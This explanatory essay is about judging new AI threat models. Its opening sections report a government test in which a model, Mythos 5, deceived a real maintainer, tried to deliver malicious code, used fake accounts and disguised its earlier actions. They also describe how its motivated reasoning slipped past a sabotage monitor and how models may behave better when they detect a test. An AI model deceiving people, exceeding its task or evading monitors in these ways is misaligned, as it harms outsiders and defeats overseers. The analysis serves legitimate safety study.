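Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusions that let it carry on. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the maintainer was real and we would expect bad arguments to mostly support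 the false conclusion. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 produced more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which rules out simple lack of ability.

Anthropic found stronger evidence in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during another exercise. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of what the original had seen, without the rest of the context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but did worse when it had a reason to misread it.

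### How common is the behaviour?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through each one several times. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
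|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because obstacles stopped it, so a more skilful model with the same tendencies might have a much higher rate.

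Newer Anthropic models had encouragingly low rates, but they were also much better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

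Anthropic's own simulation, which recreated parts of the software library incident, gives another reason not to read much into any single figure. Anthropic reports severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models rank in the same order as in AISI's test, so the simulation partially replicates it. But 30 percent is far higher than the 1 percent in AISI's test, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the scenario.

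These results also complicate the picture of models as a hot mess. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of its 43 original runs, so whether it would start was unpredictable. Once it had started, all 25 replays gave the same result, which is nearly all bias in Hägele and colleagues' terms. A system like this could be more dangerous than its average behaviour suggests. If each run has a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does is about 90 percent, and the model may be very hard to talk out of its actions in that run.

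### A new kind of misalignment?

UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Anthropic has been more reluctant to call incidents new. In September it assessed four others, including the one with the software library, and judged them more severe than anything it had reported before but not "a new kind of misalignment". It had already seen models reason in a biased way and take reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

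The two statements are compatible, since AISI was describing conduct it hadn't observed before and Anthropic was describing causes. Anthropic also mentions a loose precedent for the conduct, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code, to get the decision reversed.

But not all of Anthropic's reasons apply to the July incident. Anthropic argued that each of its four cases involved a single copy of a model, with no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Mythos 5 also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the exercise "a severe form of dishonesty",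 according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Still, the model was hiding its intentions from the maintainer, which is different from hiding them from its testers, and the cooperation served the task AISI had set.

Most of what happened fits Omohundro's example of a chess robot that harms people because they are in its way, not out of hostility. Mythos 5 acquired accounts and deceived a stranger because both seemed useful for retrieving the data. This is new evidence for the claim that a system will pursue instrumental goals nobody gave it, and much better evidence than agents' use of blocks and ramps in simulated hide-and-seek.

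Motivated reasoning has a better claim to be a new mechanism. In the usual account of deceptive alignment, the system understands what it is doing and conceals it, so an inspector who could read its thoughts would find the plan. In the software library incident, the model's written reasoning presented the attack as harmless. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning and found that the monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Soares had predicted in "Deep Deceptiveness" that an inspector might find nothing suspicious, but in his example this happens because the AI works around a block on deceptive thoughts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that training rewards models for finishing tasks, and so may favour those whose beliefs shift towards whatever lets them finish.

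If that is right, the two problems need different fixes. Removing the block on deceptive thoughts would not help Mythos 5, but rewarding accurate judgments about its situation might. This is still a hypothesis, and Anthropic found no single root cause when it searched its training data. It found biased reasoning in training runs, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, which is some evidence that training doesn't directly reward it. For now, it is safest to classify the case as new evidence about power-seeking, with a possible new pathway through which oversight fails.

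An existential catastrophe would require much more. The model was trying to finish an exercise, and according to XenoSpectrum, its attack ended when the run used up its allotted text. To cause a catastrophe, a model would need a goal that outlasts its task, or a task so large that finishing it requires control over much of the world. It would have to get past defenders who are actively looking for it, whereas a careful maintainer was enough to stop this one. It would also have to survive discovery, and UK AISI shut down every run within an hour of the first alert. Some of these obstacles could weaken as models improve, since UK AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But nothing in the incident suggests why people would permanently lose the ability to switch such a system off.

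## Judging whether a new threat model is plausible and how much risk it adds

The novelty tests classify a proposal, for example as a "new cause of a known pathway", but they don't establish whether it is worth worrying about. The assessor still has to check the story's steps to judge whether it could happen, and estimate how much it adds to the risk people already knew about. The added risk can be much less than the story's own probability, because a new danger often arises in the same futures as an old one.

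### Checking one link at a time

Bales's polycrisis includes a chain about disinformation. AI writes persuasive falsehoods, which change what people believe. People then stop trusting institutions and one another, so society responds badly to its next emergency, which becomes a catastrophe that society never recovers from. For each link, the assessor asks what evidence supports it and what could interrupt it.

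The first link already had good support when Bales finished his paper in early 2025. He cites studies in which language models wrote text about as persuasive as text by humans. The second link was weaker, because disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results by then, and it was unclear how much targeting messages at individuals would help. An assessor should look for newer studies of both links, but even excellent evidence that AI can change people's minds wouldn't show that a distrustful society can't handle a pandemic or would never recover from one.

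Several things could interrupt the chain. AI might get better at detecting false content, and people might organise against the companies that spread it, as Jedlička expects. People might also learn to doubt whatever they read. This would weaken the second link but strengthen the third, since they would also doubt the health ministry.

Blocking one essential link reduces the risk from that chain, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an assessor must also look for other routes and shared vulnerabilities. They point out that the same institutions may both prevent a disaster and help people recover from it. For example, a proposal might list government regulation and government disaster relief as separate safeguards, but both would be lost if the government collapsed.

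### Plausible enough for what?

Bales follows NASA's example and asks only whether each of his claims is plausible enough to explore, given the stakes. When he discusses cyberattacks, for instance, he leaves aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers. He acknowledges that a full evaluation would require asking whether AI's benefits would prevent the harms.

This is a sensible but low standard for deciding what to investigate. Suppose HARMS has a 60 percent probability, INTERACTION has a 30 percent probability if HARMS is true, and CATASTROPHE has a 5 percent probability if both are true. Someone might reasonably find each claim worth exploring, although the probability that all three are true is only 0.9 percent.

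A higher standard is whether a threat is probable enough to change priorities. An organisation that moves ten researchers from alignment to a new danger loses their work on alignment, so it needs at least a rough probability for the new danger, along with some idea of whether research would reduce it and how many people are already working on it. A threat can be coherent without meeting this standard. Davidson thinks one version of gradual disempowerment, in which alignment is solved, is coherent but about ten times less likely than the dangers he would put first.

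A low probability doesn't always mean a low priority. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below half a percent. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report that superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. After the tournament, the organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything on these risks yet, and they gave the most to nuclear weapons. This may be because the forecasters thought AI was a smaller problem than nuclear weapons but had attracted too little money.

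### Two opposite mistakes in multiplying probabilities

A week-long blackout in a European capital in the next ten years is at least as likely as one that happens after criminals use AI to break into the grid operator's network, because the first scenario includes every case of the second. But the second can feel more likely because it supplies a cause and is easier to picture. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more likely the conjunction fallacy.

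This mistake is easy to make with threat models because a good one has to be detailed. Detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 26 percent chance. An assessor can avoid some of this mistake by estimating the chance that the general mechanism leads to catastrophe by any route, not just the one in the story. Soares thinks the details of his story about the AI and the bacterium are unlikely, and Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on a cyberattack cutting off exactly three continents.

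Carlsmith checked for the opposite mistake, in which people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain and the product comes out too small. The effect is large when the list is long. If ten premises each have a true probability of 98 percent, their product is 82 percent, but an assessor who puts each one at 90 percent will get 35 percent.

People also forget to estimate each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Suppose that four safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail 0.01 percent of the time. But the first safeguard might fail because the whole government is paralysed, and then each of the others might have a 70 percent chance of failing too. The probability that all four fail is then about 3.4 percent, more than 300 times as high.

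Finally, a list of premises describes only one route to the disaster. A fault tree can cover several, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* includes it among the techniques for estimating existential risk. An engineer starts with the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. Where several things must all happen, she multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of each later one, given that the earlier ones have happened. Where any one of them would be enough, she adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap.

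We can't count on the two mistakes to cancel out, so it is worth doing what Carlsmith did and estimating the probability again with the same argument split into fewer premises. If ten premises give 1 percent and three give 10 percent, the estimate depends heavily on how we split the argument.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers can't measure the probability of human extinction from repeated observations, so they ask people to estimate it. The table shows median answers from a 2022 tournament, a 2023 survey of AI researchers and a 2026 panel of experts.

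| Who | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |
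| Experts, 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for long-range questions they rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for good explanations. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's mind much.

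The two groups disagreed about more than when powerful AI would arrive. They still differed widely when the organisers asked participants, in a follow-up survey, to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent.

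Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. The experts' better forecast on this question is little reason to trust them more about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

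The disagreement also shrinks when the question covers more harms and a longer period. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the worried participants 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

The survey of AI researchers was much larger but required less of each participant. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. Among the 1,321 who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, as Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial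 intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The survey's organisers defend the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They note that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't distort the result by responding more often. It answers Dietterich less well, because a suggestive question might most affect people who had never considered the subject.

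The wording of the question clearly matters. The organisers assigned versions at random, and the median answer was 10 percent for the version about losing control of AI and 5 percent for the version about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, although different people answered each version and some of the gap may come from rounding.

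The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect in a separate survey of college graduates. When respondents answered in percentages, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. The organisers then gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable defence of the 5 percent, but it doesn't show which way of asking produces better estimates.

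The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest expert figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario. Some forecasters doubted that deaths would reach a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act first. Experts in the 2022 tournament had given a 12 percent chance to a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The panels were different, but comparing them gives no sign that expert estimates have risen along with AI's abilities.

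Survey answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the audience and AI researchers partly to the fact that the audience chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question.

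Agreement between estimates can also mislead when they aren't independent. Kauk put the general question from the researcher survey to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But 18 percent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Treating their answers as further support for the human estimates would count some of the same opinions twice.

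An assessor can use these figures to choose a rough range for the baseline, but they are far too uncertain to show whether one new mechanism adds a percentage point of risk.

### Thorstad's criticism of high estimates

Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking argument give a reason to doubt high risk estimates. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks what would follow if those estimates were right. He argues that, under a range of assumptions, a high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, contrary to what many people assume.

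Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century. If we survive this century, we can expect four more on average. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains 1 percent of four centuries, or 0.04 centuries. If the risk were 1 percent per century, we could expect 99 more, and the same cut would gain about one century. The gain is roughly 25 times as large in the safer world because humanity can expect to last longer if it survives this century.

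Even tiny risks add up over a long enough time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* illustrates this part of Thorstad's argument with a risk of 0.001 percent every thousand years, which gives humanity less than a 0.005 percent chance of surviving for a billion years. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that leading models neglect considerations like this and so greatly exaggerate the value of reducing risk.

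The main reply is that we may live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall very low. If the risk were 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, survivors could expect about 1,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about ten centuries in expectation. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis has little support. But someone who gives it only a 10 percent chance should still expect the cut to add about one century, so the dispute is largely about how unlikely the hypothesis is.

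A more modest reply is that preventing the deaths of everyone alive today would be extremely valuable even if humanity had only a few centuries left. Thorstad can accept this, since he denies only that the value is astronomical.

His argument counts against a common shortcut, though it doesn't show that any particular estimate is too high. The shortcut is to multiply a very small probability by trillions of future lives and conclude that a new threat model deserves priority. That calculation also needs an estimate of how long humanity would survive its other dangers.

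### Calculating the added risk

To find how much risk a new threat model adds, we subtract the part that the baseline already covers:

Added risk = P(new) − P(new and baseline)

P(new) is the probability that the new mechanism causes an existential catastrophe. P(new and baseline) is the probability that both the new mechanism and a known one operate.

Suppose the baseline risk is 10 percent, the new threat model has a probability of 4 percent, and the overlap is 3 percent. The added risk is 4 − 3 = 1 percentage point, so the total rises to 11 percent, not 14. Now suppose remedies remove eight of the ten baseline points, including the whole overlap.

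| Futures that end in catastrophe | Before the remedies | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanisms only | 7% | 2% |
| Both | 3% | 0% |
| New mechanism only | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 11% | 3% |

The new mechanism alone accounted for one point in 11 before the remedies and accounts for one in three afterwards.

This assumes that in the overlapping futures, the new mechanism can't cause a catastrophe without the known one, just as Bales's takeover route requires AI that seeks power. If either mechanism would be enough alone, fixing the known problem wouldn't prevent a catastrophe in those futures. They would still contribute three percentage points of risk, the total would be 6 percent, and the new mechanism would be involved in four of the six points. The removal test helps tell these cases apart.

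Adding up risks while ignoring their overlap can produce totals above 100 percent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Its definition of catastrophe was far milder than extinction. Eighteen risks of exactly 10 percent add up to 180 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent if the risks were independent and 10 percent if they all occurred in the same futures.

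Forecasters on the 2026 panel disagreed about this kind of overlap. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent and of one from any cause at 15 percent. Some argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial.

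The formula also requires a baseline estimate that covers only the known arguments. An expert who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI may already be allowing for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. If so, adding a percentage point to the estimate when someone later describes one of those mechanisms would count it twice.

A new threat model can also change the baseline estimate. Bales argues that a polycrisis would make a takeover by power-seeking AI easier. An assessor who had ignored that possibility and is persuaded by the argument should raise their estimate for takeover, even though takeover was already in the baseline. Remedies for one danger can also increase another. For example, better alignment can give a would-be dictator a more obedient army, so the one point of risk from the new mechanism could grow while the baseline shrinks.

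Even one added percentage point of risk matters if the endpoint is extinction, because a 1 percent chance for a world of eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. The added risk may also be cheaper to reduce than the baseline. If many teams already work on the baseline, another $10 million might remove a thousandth of its ten points, or 0.01 points. The same money spent on a danger that nobody has studied might remove a tenth of its one point, or 0.1 points.

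The estimate of one point is uncertain, and a few months of research might change it a great deal. An investigator might find that an existing safeguard already blocks an essential link, and the assessor could then drop the proposal. Or the investigator might find that the overlap is one point instead of three, in which case the new threat model adds three points and deserves much more attention.

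## How AI companies and regulators decide to add a risk category

AI companies and regulators keep short lists of dangers and test new models for the capabilities behind each one. They rarely calculate added risk as described above. A danger on the list can delay a model's release or halt its development, so some institutions have published rules for deciding which dangers to list.

### OpenAI's five criteria

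The most explicit rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised in April 2025. OpenAI uses it to prepare for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it tests in each major new model, if the risk meets five criteria:

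1. *Plausible.* Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Tests of a model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* A plausible threat model ends in harm above OpenAI's bar.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using the tools and resources of 2021, for example. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it.
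5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent it.

Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. A group of senior staff reviews the threat model for each, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group's recommendations.

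Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". In biology, a model reaches High if it can help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can do all the work without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical model, even one it never plans to release.

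The fixed date in the "net new" criterion is useful because comparing each model only with the one before can hide a steady growth in risk. Suppose each year's best model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by a fifth. Each increase looks small, but after five years the chance is about 2.5 times what it was. OpenAI allows a moving comparison for safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

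### New to the world or new to the literature

In OpenAI's criterion, "net new" refers to what people can do with AI, not whether anyone has written about it. Bostrom wrote in 2019 about weapons that many people could make, so the argument that AI could help novices make them is not new to the literature. The threat can still meet the criterion, because a novice with the tools of 2021 couldn't have made such a weapon.

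Conversely, an argument can be original even though the outcome it describes isn't net new. An essay might be the first to describe how a gang could use AI to forge land records and take over a valley's farms, but a corrupt clerk might have been able to do the same thing just as cheaply in 2021.

The Critical threshold can cause the same confusion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI was convinced that Astra had this capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, then released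 the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

Astra introduced an unprecedented threat by OpenAI's definition, but the company had been preparing for AI-enabled hacking since it published its first framework in December 2023. Someone comparing threat models would classify Astra's results as new evidence for an existing one.

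A researcher looking for gaps in the literature wants to know whether anyone has already made the argument, while a company about to release a model wants to know what the release would let people do. A well-known argument may therefore still deserve the company's full attention.

### Splitting autonomy and moving persuasion out

When OpenAI adopted the criteria, it reorganised its categories. It split an old one, "model autonomy", into three:

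- *AI self-improvement*, which became a Tracked Category.
- *Long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because it could cause a distinct harm, a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, and because different tests measure it. The threat models for the other two abilities were not yet mature enough, so OpenAI made them Research Categories, its term for areas that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI works on better threat models and tests for these areas. Software security has a similar rule, which counts flaws separately if someone can fix them independently. One system might have all three abilities,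 but a company can measure and guard against each separately.

OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category, explaining that much of the necessary information is secret, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It didn't suggest that nuclear weapons were less destructive than it had thought.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that the risks don't fit its criteria. It didn't specify which criteria they fail. One is probably severity, since an AI system that swung an election could do great damage without killing thousands of people or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars. Another is probably measurability, because the effect of propaganda depends so much on who hears it and what else they hear. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)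 explains that the company would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate covert influence operations.

Outside critics disagreed about OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the removal correct, though its author remains somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI downgraded and excluded key risk areas.

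### Google DeepMind's different answer on manipulation

Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category much like the one OpenAI had dropped. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative mentioned a new set of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

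Google has no checklist like OpenAI's. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers a wide range of risks and analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It then defines a "Critical Capability Level", the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm. For misuse, its baseline is a world without generative AI, similar to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. It reviews its list of dangers at least once a year.

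In the April 2026 version, Google still calls its work on manipulation "exploratory". It expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, and it treats these as reasons not to recommend very expensive security. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, slow harm that society can remedy would be a reason to leave the danger off the list.

Google also made the danger easier to test by defining it narrowly. Researchers can measure whether conversations with a model change what volunteers believe, but it would be much harder to measure whether millions of such conversations, with models from many companies, gradually destroy a country's trust in its institutions. Bales's polycrisis involves this second danger, which Google's threshold doesn't cover.

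The April 2026 version also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which apply when a model could cause significant harm that falls short of severe. Reaching one leads to an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the smaller danger. The two levels so far cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list separate assessments of that model against the critical and tracked levels for weapons. OpenAI uses "tracked" to describe a whole subject, while Google uses it for a lower threshold within one.

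Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the earlier warning but finds the new levels vague. Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, and it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the level for stealth. Frontier Risk also thinks Google could better justify its choice of levels. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell why one danger is on the list and another isn't. OpenAI's criteria make that easier, at least when the company explains how it applied them.

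The two companies also group dangers differently. While OpenAI was splitting autonomy into parts, Google was merging misalignment with the danger of AI that accelerates AI research. Frontier Risk presumes that Google merged these dangers because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards.

### The European Union's open list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign must always assess four "systemic risks", which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as follows:

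- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

AI companies must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the procedure. The company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. The list can include harm to democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen in the real world. It then analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the whole process at least once before putting a model on the market.

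The AI Act limits what can go on the list. Its definition, quoted by Emergo by UL, requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This requirement is a little like OpenAI's "net new" criterion, since it excludes dangers that ordinary software poses just as much.

Dangers that are hard to measure are easier to add under the Code. Its signatories accept that precaution is particularly important where a lack of good data prevents a complete assessment, and they agree to take account of how quickly people are adopting AI and where research is heading. A company could therefore list the gradual loss of human influence as a risk and cite the rate at which businesses are replacing workers with AI. It would then have to decide how much of that risk comes from its own model and whether that much is acceptable, which would be harder.

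Adding a fifth risk to the four that every company must assess would require changing the Code. The independent experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for following frontier AI development and considering what it meant for the office's work, and they proposed a foresight unit to do this.

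The Code has already affected OpenAI's lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's obligations under the Code and a Californian law. It lists manipulation again, alongside loss of control. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the company now has two lists with different criteria for including a risk.

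| Framework | How a danger gets on the list | Harm that counts | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | It meets five criteria | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Removed in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The company's assessment, guided by legal requirements | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Included, with no risk tiers yet |
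| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The company analyses foreseeable paths to harm | "Severe" harm, or "significant" harm for some dangers | Included as exploratory |
| EU Code of Practice | Four fixed risks, plus any others that companies identify | A significant impact on the EU market | Always assessed |

### The five criteria and a slow threat

Gradual disempowerment is a good test of OpenAI's criteria because it is slow and affects a whole society.

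Gradual disempowerment is plausible in OpenAI's sense because Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal pathway to it. The criterion doesn't require the pathway to be likely. The threat is also probably net new. In 2021, oil revenue let some governments neglect their citizens, but no government could run an entire economy and army without people.

Severity depends on the version of the scenario. If people can no longer get food and shelter, the harm is far above OpenAI's bar. But OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic losses, so humanity could permanently lose control of its future without suffering "severe harm" if nobody died, people lived comfortably and the economy did well.

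The harm isn't instantaneous, so it would have to qualify as irremediable. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would, because people would have no way to regain their influence once they had lost it. Someone who thinks voters could still tax the owners of the machines would say the harm could be remedied. Permanence is the most disputed part of the argument, and a company's safety team is unlikely to settle it.

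The proposed threat model most clearly fails on measurability. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for harm. Suppose a test shows that a model can do 80 percent of office jobs. In one country, every citizen owns shares in the companies that use the model, and in another, a few families own everything. The model gets the same score in both countries, but the danger to ordinary people is very different because it depends mostly on things the test doesn't measure, such as who owns the companies.

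The danger also isn't a property of any single model. If ten suppliers each have a tenth of the market and one withdraws its model, the other nine can take over its customers. Testing the withdrawn model more carefully would have made little difference.

### Should a danger have to be measurable?

Critics can object that the measurability criterion excludes structural risks almost automatically. Companies test one model at a time, while structural risks depend on competition, laws and the combined effect of many systems. A danger could be probable and enormous and still stay off the list because no test of a single model would reveal it. The treatment of nuclear weapons shows that this can happen even to a danger everyone takes seriously.

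The Research Categories could have included such dangers until better tests exist, but all five concern what an individual model can do or how it might behave. OpenAI could have put persuasion there while it looked for better measures, but chose to remove it.

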